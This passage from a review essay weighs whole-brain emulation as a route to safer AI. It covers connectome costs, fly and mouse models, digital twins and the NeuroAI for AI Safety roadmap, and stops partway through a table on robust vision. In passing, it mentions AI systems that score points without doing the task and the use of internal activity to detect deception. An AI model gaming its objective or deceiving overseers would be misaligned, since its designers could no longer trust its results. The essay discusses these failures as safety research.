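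The Berkeley group on high-fidelity emulation estimated that a whole mouse connectome would cost $30–400 million. That is plausible only if software does nearly all the proofreading, which it might. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest AI methods have reduced important kinds of error by a factor of ten or more, and that proofreading a volume of about a cubic millimetre now costs roughly as much as imaging it. Molecular barcodes like those E11 Bio is developing could also help software match separated pieces of the same neuron. But no one has yet traced a whole mammalian brain this way, and rare errors matter more in neurons with long branches.

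### What a connectome leaves out

A perfect tracing would show that one neuron forms, say, twelve synapses on another. Researchers would still have to find out how strongly the first affects the second, how quickly the effect fades, and whether experience will change it. Electron microscope images give only limited help in telling whether a neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours.

Signals also travel outside synapses. Bentley told the Oxfordshire workshop that molecular studies of *C. elegans* had found that most neurotransmitter receptors are on cells that receive no synapses from the cells releasing those neurotransmitters.

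In 2023 Randi and colleagues tested cause and effect directly by using light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and watching how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often did not spread as expected from the wiring. Many of the fast effects seemed to depend on neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act on cells some distance away. The worm makes more than 300 of them, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that accounts for them. They also caution that differences between worms and mammals limit how far findings from the worm apply.

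Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are another gap. Renaud Jolivet of Maastricht University told the Oxfordshire workshop that they make up 80% of the cells in the cortex, contribute to its computations and change their own structure. There are few models of how they do this. One group at the workshop wanted to build a brain model that included glia, and estimated that a first attempt would cost $3 million and a complete version would take 50 years. If emulation needs glia in that much detail, it is a very long way off. A rough approximation may be enough, but nobody has shown that it is.

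An emulation also has to learn. Zebrafish larvae need to make new proteins to learn, over the long term, to ignore a repeated stimulus. A model of this would have to include which genes a neuron switches on, when, and how the products of those genes alter its synapses. A scan shows the state of the synapses at one moment but not the rules by which they change.

Some details evidently matter less. As many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex, yet they all show typical worm behavior. A simulation of a typical worm could therefore get many synapses wrong. An emulation of a particular person could tolerate fewer such errors, because it must preserve the differences between that person and others.

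### Plans for filling the gaps

At the 2023 workshop, Dalrymple presented a plan for uploading that assumed advanced AI was ten years away. He suggested expansion microscopy with fluorescent antibodies, which could show the receptors at each synapse. Automated machines would slice the brain and distribute the pieces to many microscopes working in parallel. He rejected both electron microscopy with lipid stains and "neural dust", tiny implanted sensors that communicate by ultrasound.

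To learn how to interpret the images, Dalrymple wanted to experiment on slices of living human brain and on organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from human cells. Researchers could stimulate the tissue, record its responses, and train an AI system to infer those responses from images. The system would then fill in the missing properties from images of a complete brain. This plan tackles the translation problem directly and uses human tissue, but neither a slice nor an organoid has a body, a life history or the long-range connections of a whole brain. A system trained on them might miss anything that depends on these features.

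Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome was much more optimistic. McIntyre thought it possible to upload a human within five years, and to scan every synapse of a brain within one year for less than $100 million. McIntyre expected transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, to learn the "structural language of the brain" much as they had learned human language. The whole process would be differentiable, so errors in the final model's behaviour could be used to adjust every earlier stage automatically. McIntyre wanted to try simpler brains first, and conceded that plasticity would be hard to capture.

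McIntyre's forecast of five years from the workshop, or May 2028, looks badly off. By late 2025, the largest piece of human brain that anyone had mapped at the level of synapses was about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and people had fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Language models learned from an enormous amount of text, but there is no comparable collection of brains with both their structure and their activity recorded.

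Some evidence suggests that the general approach can work. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system using its wiring and gene-expression data, which indicated each synapse's sign (whether it excites or inhibits). They did not measure the neurons' other properties, but set them by training the model to detect motion in short film clips. The model's neurons then showed several kinds of selectivity that biologists had already found in flies, and the model did much worse when the researchers removed the correct wiring or synaptic signs.

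The method worked because researchers know that this part of the fly's brain detects motion. They can't specify the task as precisely for most of the human brain.

### Running the model and testing it

Hardware is a smaller obstacle than one might expect. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple real-time simulation of a mouse brain would need about 0.1 petaFLOP/s, or 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per second, and one to two terabytes of memory. A single advanced graphics processor can do that much arithmetic but has at most 288 gigabytes of memory, so the simulation would have to be split among at least four to eight processors that exchange signals quickly. Michael Andregg of Fathom Radiant argued at the 2023 workshop that most estimates leave out the cost of this communication. Networking equipment then cost about $10 per gigabit per second.

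These estimates assume fairly simple neurons. Dmitri Chklovskii, a neuroscientist at the Simons Foundation, thinks existing models of neurons are either too simple for emulation or unnecessarily detailed. He treats a neuron as a controller that acts to influence the signals it receives, and hopes to derive a standard unit that researchers could place at every point in a connectome. If the right unit were much more complicated than current ones, emulation would need more hardware.

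Koene's staged tests for checking a running model would start with artificial neural circuits whose every property is known. Researchers would put such a circuit through a simulated scan, try to reconstruct it and compare the result with the original. In 2023 his group estimated that the project would cost between $550,000 and just under $1 million, plus building costs if it worked without a partner laboratory, and might produce a proof of concept within a year. By 2024 a platform with problems of increasing difficulty existed, and Koene had reduced the many possible criteria for a successful emulation to eight. Another team at the 2023 workshop wanted to delete information from a trained neural network, as an imperfect scanner might, and see whether machine learning could restore the network's function.

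Byrnes doubts that this kind of progress leads to an upload. He has given eight examples to support his view that uploading requires reverse engineering, which means understanding what the parts of the brain are for. Without this understanding, someone copying a circuit has to measure every property that might matter, and may have no idea why the copy misbehaves.

Koene's tests could settle part of this disagreement. If researchers can recover a circuit's function from incomplete scans without knowing what the circuit does, copying without understanding becomes more plausible. But an artificial circuit contains only the mechanisms its designers included. If they left out neuropeptides, even a perfect test result wouldn't show whether the reconstruction method would miss neuropeptides in a brain. Success with artificial circuits is necessary for Koene's approach, but convincing evidence against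 Byrnes would have to come from an animal.

### How far researchers have got with each animal

The 2025 survey by Zanichelli and colleagues covers five species:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring | Recordings | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Around ten connectomes | About half the neurons | Moves through a simulated environment towards a chemical |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brains imaged; proofreading under way | About 80% of the brain, at around one image per second | Individual circuits; a robot that holds its position in moving water |
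| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | Proofread female brain; proofread male brain and nerve cord | Most of the brain's volume, but without distinguishing every neuron | Whole-brain model tested on feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, partly proofread | Up to a million neurons, twice per second | Pieces of cortex with partly guessed wiring |
| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre | Very small areas in patients | Human-sized simulations with simplified biology, mainly to test hardware |

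No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any of these animals at once. BAAIWorm, a worm model that Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, connects 136 detailed neurons to a simulated body with 96 muscles. It zigzags towards a chemical much as a real worm does. The team checked five of the model's neurons against electrical measurements from worms. They adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings, so that resemblance is weak evidence that the synapses are right.

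Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without using the wiring. The networks could predict the worms' neural activity for at most about 20 seconds. If more data kept improving the predictions at the same rate, predicting about two minutes would take recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms, though better methods might need fewer. This suggests that activity recordings alone may be an inefficient substitute for measuring how neurons affect one another.

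### The simulated fly

The strongest evidence that wiring can predict function comes from the fly. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a model of more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses from the FlyWire connectome. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. The effect of neuron j on neuron i is

wᵢⱼ = sⱼ × nᵢⱼ × W

where nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from j to i, and sⱼ is +1 if j excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them. W is the strength of a single synapse and is the same everywhere. It was the only number the team had to fit. They chose it so that activating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times per second made a motor neuron that extends the feeding tube fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

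The team then activated or silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on flies. Of the model's 164 predictions, 91% were correct. It also predicted that one little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding. These results are impressive for a model with one fitted number, and they show that a connectome can be very informative despite what it leaves out. Shiu also co-authored the 2025 survey, but the experiments he compared the model with are independent of the survey.

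Most of the tests concerned feeding and grooming, in which a signal travels fairly directly from a sense organ to a movement. Wiring probably matters most in circuits like these. The model's neurons are silent until someone activates them, whereas a living brain is always active. The model also has no gap junctions, which pass electrical signals directly between cells, and it treats dopamine, serotonin and octopamine as simple excitatory signals. It does not learn, and in the original tests it did not control a body. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no one had simulated a whole fly brain with all its neurons active at their normal resting levels.

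Other researchers have simulated the fly's body. NeuroMechFly has 65 body segments and can walk, groom itself, follow a scent and avoid obstacles. A later version uses the vision model by Lappalainen and colleagues to follow another fly. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) built a different virtual fly that walks and flies realistically using an ordinary artificial neural network, which shows that lifelike movement does not require anything like a fly's brain.

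This matters when judging the 2026 claims that someone had emulated a fly. Connecting a model brain based on FlyWire to a simulated body would be real progress, because the model would have to respond to the consequences of its own movements. But if it still lacked learning, resting activity and realistic chemical signalling, it would omit much of what separates an emulation from a simulation. Judging the claims would also require knowing how much of the movement came from the connectome and how much from controllers that engineers had trained separately. A better test would be to change the virtual fly's circumstances or damage its brain in ways not used to build the model, and compare its behaviour with that of real flies under the same changes.

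### From the fly to the mouse

The nearest thing to a test case in mammals is MICrONS, a project that studied one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons over 14 sessions, nearly 20 hours in total, and then imaged the same tissue with an electron microscope. The resulting dataset contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses detected by software, of which people have proofread only a small fraction.

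Data like these could show how a neuron's shape and connections relate to its activity, which the translation step requires. But the sample is about 0.2% of the brain, and most of the inputs to its neurons come from outside the sample. Researchers therefore cannot simulate it without guessing much of its input. Zanichelli and colleagues report that current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of a mouse brain.

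### The price of a human emulation

The Berkeley group estimated in 2024 that a human emulation would cost $2–4 billion, covering the connectome, the modelling of its function and efficient software to run it. The group expected research and development to take about 10 years, with about five to construct the first emulation. Rao calls these ballpark figures and notes that not all participants agreed on them. More money might speed up the work by letting researchers pursue several techniques at once.

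The $2–4 billion budget looks low compared with costs so far. It comes to 2 to 5 cents for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons, and it also has to cover everything after the mapping. The recent zebrafish work cost about $100 per neuron, so the cost would have to fall by a factor of at least 2,000. The cost per neuron fell by a factor of 165 in the nearly four decades between the original worm connectome and the zebrafish work, although AI has made progress faster recently. The estimate could still turn out right, but only if tracing becomes almost fully automatic and a fast imaging method works.

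On the website for the 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues are more optimistic about small brains than large ones. They suggest that faithful models of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies, bees and small fish, might be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars at most. They see data as the main obstacle, more than hardware or algorithms. For humans, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives "likely a few decades". This is not an independent forecast, because an Allen Institute researcher helped write the 2025 report.

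### The 2025 report and its order of work

At the end of the 2023 workshop, participants agreed to update the 2008 roadmap and hoped to publish the new version at the 2024 meeting. They were still planning it in Berkeley in May 2024. Sandberg, Koene, Thiergart and three others wanted chapters on criteria for success, approaches and timelines, with appendices on uses in AI safety. They expected to finish in a few months.

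The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* is a separate project from the roadmap. Schons and Isaak Freeman began it in November 2024 as an article, and none of its five authors belonged to the roadmap group, although three had attended the Berkeley workshop. The report now serves the roadmap's technical purpose, and Sandberg called it the most useful quantitative update he had seen. But it does not discuss ethics, consciousness or whether a copy would keep someone's personality. It mentions alignment only briefly, as one reason for interest in emulation, and does not give the promised account of how emulation would make AI safer.

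The report does offer a definition that is easier to apply than the one from 2008. Zanichelli and colleagues place models on seven scales:

- how accurately the model reproduces the wiring
- how much of the brain it covers
- how many types of cell it distinguishes
- whether its connections change with experience
- how much detail each neuron has
- how it represents chemicals that alter the behaviour of whole circuits
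- how finely it divides time

A "minimal brain emulation" must meet a set of requirements on these scales. To count as covering the whole brain, a model must include at least 90% of the neurons. A model that meets all the requirements has the right kind of parts but could still predict the animal's behaviour badly, since the report treats accuracy as a separate question. None of the models it reviewed scored highly on every dimension.

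The report recommends starting with the worm, the larval zebrafish and the fly. Researchers would record an animal's activity, stimulate its neurons to see which affect which, and then map its wiring and molecules, all in the same individual. They could then remove details from the resulting model to find out which ones a faithful emulation needs. In one promising case, researchers have recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a single zebrafish during nine kinds of task and are now mapping that fish's connectome.

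The report recommends that other teams work in parallel to make mammalian brain mapping cheaper and to build computers suited to large simulations. Researchers would use small animals to work out rules for inferring function from structure, then apply those rules to mammals whose neurons they cannot all record. The report suggests that focused research organisations, which assemble a dedicated team for one large technical goal, could do this better than separate academic laboratories.

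This is a sensible order, since a method that fails on a fly is unlikely to work on a person. The last step is the most doubtful, because rules learned from a young zebrafish may not hold for human neurons, and researchers would have far fewer recordings from a human brain to help them find the error. Dalrymple's experiments on human tissue and larger versions of MICrONS would help, but they would test the rules on small samples, while the claim that an emulation has kept a person's character concerns the whole brain.

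## Low-fidelity emulation: training models on recordings and behaviour

In low-fidelity emulation, researchers train a network on recordings of brain activity and behaviour. The network doesn't have to resemble the brain internally, so this approach avoids the translation step. Proponents hope that a network that predicts both well enough, in enough different situations, will serve as a copy of an animal and eventually of a person.

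### How the method works

A digital twin is a model trained to predict the responses of a particular animal or person. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds. A sensory digital twin predicts how neurons respond to what the animal sees or hears. It learns a function f such that s(t) ≈ f(i(t)), where i(t) is the stimulus at time t and s(t) is the neurons' activity. An embodied digital twin must also produce the animal's movements and account for how those movements change the world and therefore what the animal senses next. An emulation would have to be embodied in this way, but most results so far come from sensory twins.

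Building an embodied twin takes roughly five steps:

1. Record as many neurons as possible while the animal behaves naturally, and film its movements and surroundings.
2. Divide the recordings into tokens, the small units that a network takes in, and find a way to combine data from different animals.
3. Train the network to predict the next moment of activity and behaviour from the moments before it, much as a language model predicts the next word.
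4. Connect the network to a simulated body in a simulated environment, so that its outputs affect its later inputs.
5. Test it in situations that the training data left out, and under interventions such as silencing some of the neurons.

The method appeals to people who expect AGI soon because it uses the same networks and training techniques as current AI, and because projects can start with existing recording equipment. Proponents also took some encouragement from language models, which had acquired surprisingly general abilities by imitating text, without anyone working out how the writers' brains had produced it.

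Researchers might also not need to record every neuron, because neurons often vary together, so brain activity has fewer independent dimensions than the brain has neurons. Mineault and colleagues estimated about 30 dimensions for the worm, hundreds for the larval zebrafish and, by extrapolation, between 10,000 and a million for the mouse. The true numbers may be higher, since the estimates rose with the number of neurons included, and an animal that does little in the laboratory shows only part of what its brain can do.

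### Mouse uploads and cloned behaviour

One group at the 2023 workshop in Oxfordshire proposed a project called Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads, at a cost of about $10 million. According to Foresight Institute, the group would record extensive video and audio of a mouse throughout its life. It would then use machine learning to search for an artificial network that could have produced the mouse's behaviour, starting from assumptions about how the network should be built and wired. When the mouse was two years old, the group would give it new tasks and compare its reactions with those of the network, its virtual twin. A scan of the mouse's connectome would provide a further check that the two were functionally equivalent.

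Testing the twin on new tasks makes sense, because a model can reproduce familiar behaviour without learning what causes it. But video and audio don't capture smell or whisker touch, which mice rely on heavily and which Mineault and colleagues describe as hard to simulate. The budget also looks too small for the final check, since the Berkeley workshop's lowest estimate for a mouse connectome was $30 million.

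Catalin Mitelut planned to add neural recordings from rodents moving freely in an open enclosure, then use the kind of model that works for language to predict both the animals' behaviour and the state of their neurons. He is especially interested in the role of spontaneous activity in how animals come to act. According to Rao, Mitelut wanted to know whether modelling these dynamics could be enough for an emulation, without the long study of mechanisms that the high-fidelity route requires.

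His grant from Foresight Institute is to develop a "Turing test" for cloned organisms. Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed the best-known test of this type for animals, in which a virtual animal passes if an observer cannot distinguish it from its living counterpart in a virtual environment. Mineault and colleagues compare this to judging a climate model rather than a weather forecast. A virtual beaver has to do the sort of thing that real beavers do, but it doesn't have to match exactly what the real beaver will do tomorrow.

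This standard avoids penalising a good model for the chaotic drift that affects even excellent copies, but it is a weak standard for copying an individual. A virtual beaver could pass without having any of the recorded beaver's memories. The equivalent test for a person might show that a model behaves like a human being, but a project that had chosen a trustworthy person to copy would also need to know that the model behaves like that person.

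Patrick Mineault's proposal at the Berkeley workshop was less ambitious. He wanted virtual brains mainly so that neuroscientists could run experiments faster, with fewer animals and less surgery. They could try an idea on the model first, then confirm interesting results in a living brain. A model could be useful for this even if it inherited nobody's values, so the case for virtual neuroscience doesn't depend on the case for emulation as a safety measure.

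### Whether there is enough data

Mineault thought there might already be nearly enough data to train such models. He estimated that about a million hours of neural recordings would correspond to a trillion tokens. A million hours is 3.6 billion seconds, so his estimate implies

10¹² tokens ÷ (3.6 × 10⁹ seconds) ≈ 280 tokens per second.

Rao does not say what Mineault counted as a token. A rate of 280 tokens per second could mean one reading per second from each of 280 neurons, or ten readings per second from each of 28 electrodes. In text, a token is a word or part of a word, but neuroscience has no equally settled unit.

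*OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026), a later project by another team, shows how much the choice matters. The team trained a model on more than 150 billion neural tokens, counting each sample of one neuron's activity as a token. Their recordings cover 2.3 million neurons in 323 sessions, or about 7,100 neurons per session, each sampled 6 to 14 times per second. That is roughly 43,000 to 100,000 tokens per second, at least 150 times the rate in Mineault's estimate. At that rate, a laboratory could collect a trillion tokens in about 3,000 to 6,500 hours.

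A trillion neural tokens may contain much less information than a trillion tokens of text, because successive samples from the same neuron are often similar and the thousands of neurons recorded in one session are all responding to the same film. Recording twice as many neurons doubles the number of tokens, but the tokens still cover the same set of experiences.

There are also too few hours of recordings. Later in 2024, Mineault and colleagues counted about 100,000 hours of neural data in open archives, a tenth of the million hours in his estimate. The largest share of those hours came from electrodes in the brains of people being monitored for epilepsy. Recordings of single neurons in animals came to about 3.3 million neuron-hours (one neuron recorded for one hour). Ten datasets, mostly of zebrafish and mice, supplied more than 94% of the neuron-hours in the main archive. Closed datasets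 could add to the total, but almost none of this material comes from individual neurons in people going about ordinary life.

The same roadmap estimates how much recording a sensory twin needs. Mineault and colleagues combined ten studies of how well models predict the responses of visual neurons. They measured accuracy as the fraction of explainable variance, meaning the share of a neuron's variation that a perfect model could predict. Accuracy rose with recording time t along an S-shaped curve,

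accuracy = σ(a log t + c),

where σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, and a and c are constants fitted to each brain area. Extrapolating the curves to 80% accuracy gave about 3 hours of recording for the primary visual cortex of macaques, 8 hours for that of mice and 26 hours for V4, an area further along the macaque's visual pathway. The studies mostly used natural images for both training and testing, so these are best-case figures.

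Most such models consist of a shared core, which turns an image into a set of features, and a separate readout for each neuron, which combines those features to predict its activity. If the core is wrong, no amount of data for the readout will make the predictions accurate. In one set of mouse data, Mineault and colleagues found that the core's curve had a slope of 0.15, compared with 1.13 for the readout. Doubling the data moves the readout a certain distance along its curve. Moving the core equally far would take about 2^(1.13/0.15), or 185, times as much data. Researchers can pool data from many animals to train a core, but Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that the result is a static model of several animals combined. A model that can learn, or that represents one individual, would probably need more data.

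### The 2024 estimates

Rao gives two sets of estimates for low-fidelity emulation. One comes from the workshop's comparison of the four pathways, and the other from the working group on low-fidelity emulation, whose members included Mitelut, Cannell and Shiu:

| Animal | Comparison of pathways | Working group |
|---|---|---|
| Non-mammal | No estimate | $2.5–10 million; 2–4 years |
| Mouse | $20 million or more; 4 years | $5–10 million |
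| Macaque | $100 million; 5–6 years | No estimate |
| Human | $1–2 billion; 7 years | Up to 20 years |

The difference between the two estimates for a human, 7 and 20 years, matters a lot to anyone worried about AGI in the next decade. The working group was describing a "comprehensive" human model, so the shorter estimate may assume a less complete one.

The human budget is 50 to 100 times the minimum for a mouse, although a human brain has more than 1,000 times as many neurons. Scaling the budget by neuron count may be too pessimistic, since a model can learn from a sample of neurons. But laboratories can insert instruments into a mouse's brain in ways that would be unacceptable in a healthy person. The estimates include no explanation of how a project would obtain comparable human data within seven years, and the working group itself called for new neural technologies.

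The mouse estimate is easier to check. By that estimate, a project that started in mid-2024 with $20 million should produce an emulation by mid-2028. Foresight Institute's $1 million prize is for a mouse emulation of this kind. Published models of the mouse brain had become much larger by 2026 but still covered only part of it.

### The mouse that watched films

Wang, Fahey and colleagues published *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* in *Nature* in 2025. A foundation model is trained on a large and varied dataset and can be adapted to new uses. The team recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice. The mice watched video clips while on a treadmill with their heads fixed in place.

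The team's network used the position of the mouse's eye to work out what the mouse could see, and used its running speed and pupil size as signs of its state. A shared core converted this information into visual features, and readouts used these to predict the activity of each neuron. The team trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons. They then kept the core fixed and fitted only the other parts of the network to new mice.

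They measured accuracy by the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, scaled so that a perfect model would score 1 despite noise in the recordings. With the shared core, models of all the new mice reached a median above 0.65 on new natural videos with less than 30 minutes of training data. Models trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour. The shared core also helped with unfamiliar images. After 16 minutes of training on natural videos, the models scored above 0.55 on drifting striped patches, which had not been used in training.

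Wang and colleagues also used the model to estimate which line orientation each neuron preferred. For the 11% of neurons with the strongest preferences, the median error was 4 degrees. They also used the way the model read out each neuron's activity to predict its anatomical cell type. Their accuracy across 11 types was 32%, compared with 9% by chance. This suggests that the model had learned more about the neurons than their responses to particular films.

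Still, a correlation of 0.65 corresponds to only about 42% of the explainable variance (0.65² ≈ 0.42). Every new stimulus was also an image shown on a screen to a mouse whose head was held still. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers only parts of the visual system under passive viewing. It takes the mouse's running as an input and doesn't predict what the mouse will do.

The design also limits which interventions the model can predict. Its neurons are outputs of the shared core and have no connections to one another, so silencing one would not affect the rest, whereas silencing a real neuron can affect the neurons it connects to. Mineault and colleagues list this gap between correlation and cause as a general problem for digital twins. One remedy is to stimulate neurons and train the model on the effects, as researchers have begun to do in the worm, but this would be much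 harder for a large brain.

### More data, and what it leaves unsolved

Willeke and colleagues used data from 17 times as many neurons as the *Nature* study, recorded in 73 mice. Their model can predict neurons' responses to a video, forecast neural activity from earlier activity, and infer the animal's behaviour from its neural activity. It outperformed specialised models on nearly all the tests. However, the behaviour consists only of running speed and four measurements of the pupil, and the model forecasts a single second of activity in 3,072 neurons at a time. The worm models described earlier predicted activity for up to about 20 seconds, though in a far simpler animal.

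Predictions kept improving with more data, but enlarging the network stopped helping at a moderate size. Willeke and colleagues suggest that much larger datasets might produce sudden new abilities, as happened with language models, but they have not seen this yet. If data is the main constraint even for mouse visual cortex, getting enough of it for a human emulation will be much harder.

Results from monkeys suggest that some brain areas are harder to model than others. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) trained digital twins to predict how neurons respond to new images, and kept only neurons whose predicted and actual responses had a correlation above 0.4. In the primary visual cortex, 84% of neurons passed, compared with 52% in V4. The study used different networks for the two areas, so the comparison isn't exact, but it fits the expectation that neurons further from the eye are harder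 to predict. The areas involved in planning and moral judgement are further still, and their activity depends much less on the images shown on a screen.

To record activity across a whole human brain, most researchers have to use functional MRI, which measures changes in blood flow. Willeke and colleagues cite a 2025 model by d'Ascoli and colleagues that predicts these measurements from the video, sound and text a person takes in. At the Berkeley workshop, Aurelia Song of Nectome proposed an emulation route based on functional MRI alone, though Song thought adding a connectome might make it more accurate. However, each point in such a scan averages over tens of thousands of neurons, and Mineault and colleagues note that many different models fit the averages equally well. They consider it more feasible to train a model on macaque data first and then adjust it with human scans.

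Good predictions do not guarantee that a model works as the brain does, even when the data come from single neurons. Neuroscientists have begun to study the 2025 *Nature* model much as they would study an animal. *Manifolds and Modules* (2025) looked for counterparts of its components in the mouse visual system. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) found that the model processes stimuli differently from the mouse over time, and called it only a "partial digital twin". According to *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026), the field still lacks a systematic way to evaluate what such models compute internally. This gives neuroscientists a reason to check the model's predictions in animals, but it is a more serious problem for the safety argument, which relies on the copy using the same mechanism as the original in new situations.

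### Filling the gaps with something that isn't human

The main objection to low-fidelity emulation is that it fills every gap in the data with machinery that did not come from the person. Suppose that engineers train a model to minimise

L = N + B + λT,

where N is its error in predicting neural activity, B its error in predicting behaviour, T a measure of its failures at useful tasks, and λ the weight they give to those tasks. Many different settings of the network may predict the recordings equally well, so N and B will be the same for all of them. Training will then favour the settings that perform the tasks best, whether or not they resemble the person's brain. If λ is zero, the choice between those settings depends on the quirks of the network and the training method.

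Engineers would be tempted to train the model partly on task success, because that is much easier to measure than whether the model solves a problem as a particular person would, and because a model that can't do anything useful is hard to justify. Mineault and colleagues themselves suggest using reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for success, to teach virtual animals tasks that the recordings cover poorly. They compare this to the way developers turn a language model into a chatbot. The reward would then determine what the model learned in the situations where one would most want to know what the original would have done.

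Any emulation with the wrong learning rules would gradually drift, and an artificial learning rule would add to that drift. The model's abilities might improve even as its values moved away from the person's. Training first on macaques would cause another problem, because any parts of the model that the human data failed to correct would still reflect the macaque data.

Leaving out long-term learning would avoid most of this, but a second objection is that an emulation accurate for only a minute would offer little that a language model does not, and training a language model doesn't require electrodes in people's brains.

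### The replies

Proponents answer the first objection by saying that gaps can be small. Mineault and colleagues argue that brain recordings may constrain a model more than behaviour alone, and that a body, a connectome and causal experiments could constrain it further. They reason that only a small proportion of systems capable of intelligent behaviour would be safe for people, and that each constraint might rule out more of the unsafe ones, but they acknowledge that this premise still needs careful examination.

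There is some evidence that training can find the biological solution when the task is right and the constraints are tight. The fly vision model from the previous section learned by performing a task, which is what the objection warns about, yet with the correct wiring its neurons came to respond much like those of real flies. Diego Aldarondo and colleagues trained a network to make a virtual rat imitate the movements of real ones, and the network's internal activity resembled activity in the parts of the rats' brains that control movement. But both examples concern perception or movement, and no one knows what task would lead a network to the biological solution for honesty or concern for others.

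The reply to the second objection is that longer emulations could come later. Researchers could add learning as they collected recordings over days and weeks, and judge the model by its general patterns of behaviour instead of its moment-to-moment accuracy. The Berkeley working group also hoped that a short-lived model would improve the treatment of neurological and psychiatric disorders, which would be a good reason to build one but wouldn't help much with the danger from AI.

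Mineault and colleagues also argue that a simulated brain need only be safer than the other routes to AGI. Even by that standard, low-fidelity emulation has to be compared with language models, which developers build by much the same methods. Its advantage over them depends on how much the brain data changes what the network learns. Researchers could test this by training two otherwise identical networks, one on mouse behaviour alone and the other on mouse behaviour and neural activity, and comparing how well each predicts what mice do in unfamiliar situations. If the neural data made little difference, it would be hard to argue that such data would give a model human values.

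## The NeuroAI for AI Safety roadmap and its seven approaches

The roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, the source of many estimates in the previous section, covers the simulation of whole minds, but it mostly focuses on less ambitious uses of neuroscience. Mineault and colleagues think particular features of the brain, such as the reliability of human vision, could make AI safer without anyone copying a person. The Amaranth Foundation, a philanthropy that funds neuroscience and longevity research, released the roadmap in November 2024. The document is about 100 pages long and is written for neuroscientists curious about AI safety and AI safety funders considering neuroscience.

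The original version assessed seven approaches. Anthony Zador, who had earlier proposed the Turing test for virtual animals, contributed an eighth to the April 2025 revision.

### Copying properties instead of people

In 2014 Bostrom gave three reasons why simulated people would be a safer route to AGI than the alternatives. The simulations would be understandable to people, they would have human motives, and the work would need so much scanning and recording equipment that everyone could see it coming. Mineault and colleagues find flaws in all three. People might not be able to follow the reasoning of a simulation that runs much faster than they do. Human motives include aggression and the desire for power. A crude simulation might help its makers build the next one, so progress could still be sudden. They add that copying even an exemplary person, such as Gandhi, would raise difficult questions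 about identity and values.

"NeuroAI for AI Safety" proposes that researchers choose a desirable property, work out how the brain produces it, and build only that into an AI system. Its main examples are robust perception, cooperation and theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want.

Partial success with the selective approach would therefore still be useful, whereas an incomplete emulation of a person might be worse than none. But the selective approach gives up the main attraction of emulation, that nobody would have to specify human values. Someone has to decide which properties of the brain to copy and check that they still work in a system otherwise unlike a brain.

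The roadmap sorts safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance, following a framework that DeepMind published in 2018. Specification means getting a system to do what its designers meant, which fails when, for example, a system scores points without doing the task. Robustness means behaving safely when inputs are unfamiliar or hostile. In one robustness failure, an image classifier confidently labelled a photograph of a chihuahua as a microwave after someone changed the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Assurance means being able to check that a system is working as intended, for instance by examining its internal activity for signs of deception.

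The approaches, in the roadmap's order and wording:

| Approach | What it should improve | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer sensory systems | Robustness | Recordings of how brains respond to adversarial images |
| Build embodied digital twins | All three, by simulating a mind | Recordings of natural behaviour |
| Build biophysically detailed models | All three, by simulating a mind | Connectomes, and the properties of cells that they leave out |
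| Develop better cognitive architectures | Assurance, and simulation of a mind | Large sets of behavioural data; new programming tools |
| Use brain data to finetune AI | Specification and robustness | Long, high-quality recordings from people |
| Build an evolutionary curriculum | Specification | A suitable sequence of tasks and environments |
| Infer the brain's loss functions | Specification | Different loss functions explain the same recordings |
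| Use neuroscience methods for interpretability | Assurance | Many of the methods suit systems unlike today's language models |

### Borrowing robust vision

The chihuahua photograph is an adversarial example. To make one, an attacker takes an image x with correct label y and looks for a small change δ that makes the classifier f as wrong as possible:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with no pixel changed by more than ε,

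where L measures the classifier's error. Classifiers are vulnerable because many patterns in the training images predict the label, and a lot of these patterns are fragile. They work well on ordinary images but stop working after a slight change. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps, and fragile patterns outnumber sturdy ones. Animals evolved in a world where mistaking a predator for something else was costly, so their visual systems presumably favour the sturdy ones.

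The best defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network as it learns and train it on the altered images. Mineault and colleagues report that the most robust networks on CIFAR, a standard collection of tiny pictures, took as much computing power to train as GPT-3.5 and still did worse than people. Matching people on larger photographs might take several orders of magnitude more computing power than GPT-4 did.

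Several groups have tried to borrow robustness from animals instead. They train a network to label images correctly and, at the same time, to respond to those images somewhat as an animal's visual neurons do. The roadmap collects four such studies, all from before 2025:

| Recordings used | Network | Test | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 neurons in mouse primary visual cortex | ResNet-18 | Random noise on small grey pictures | 22.5% |
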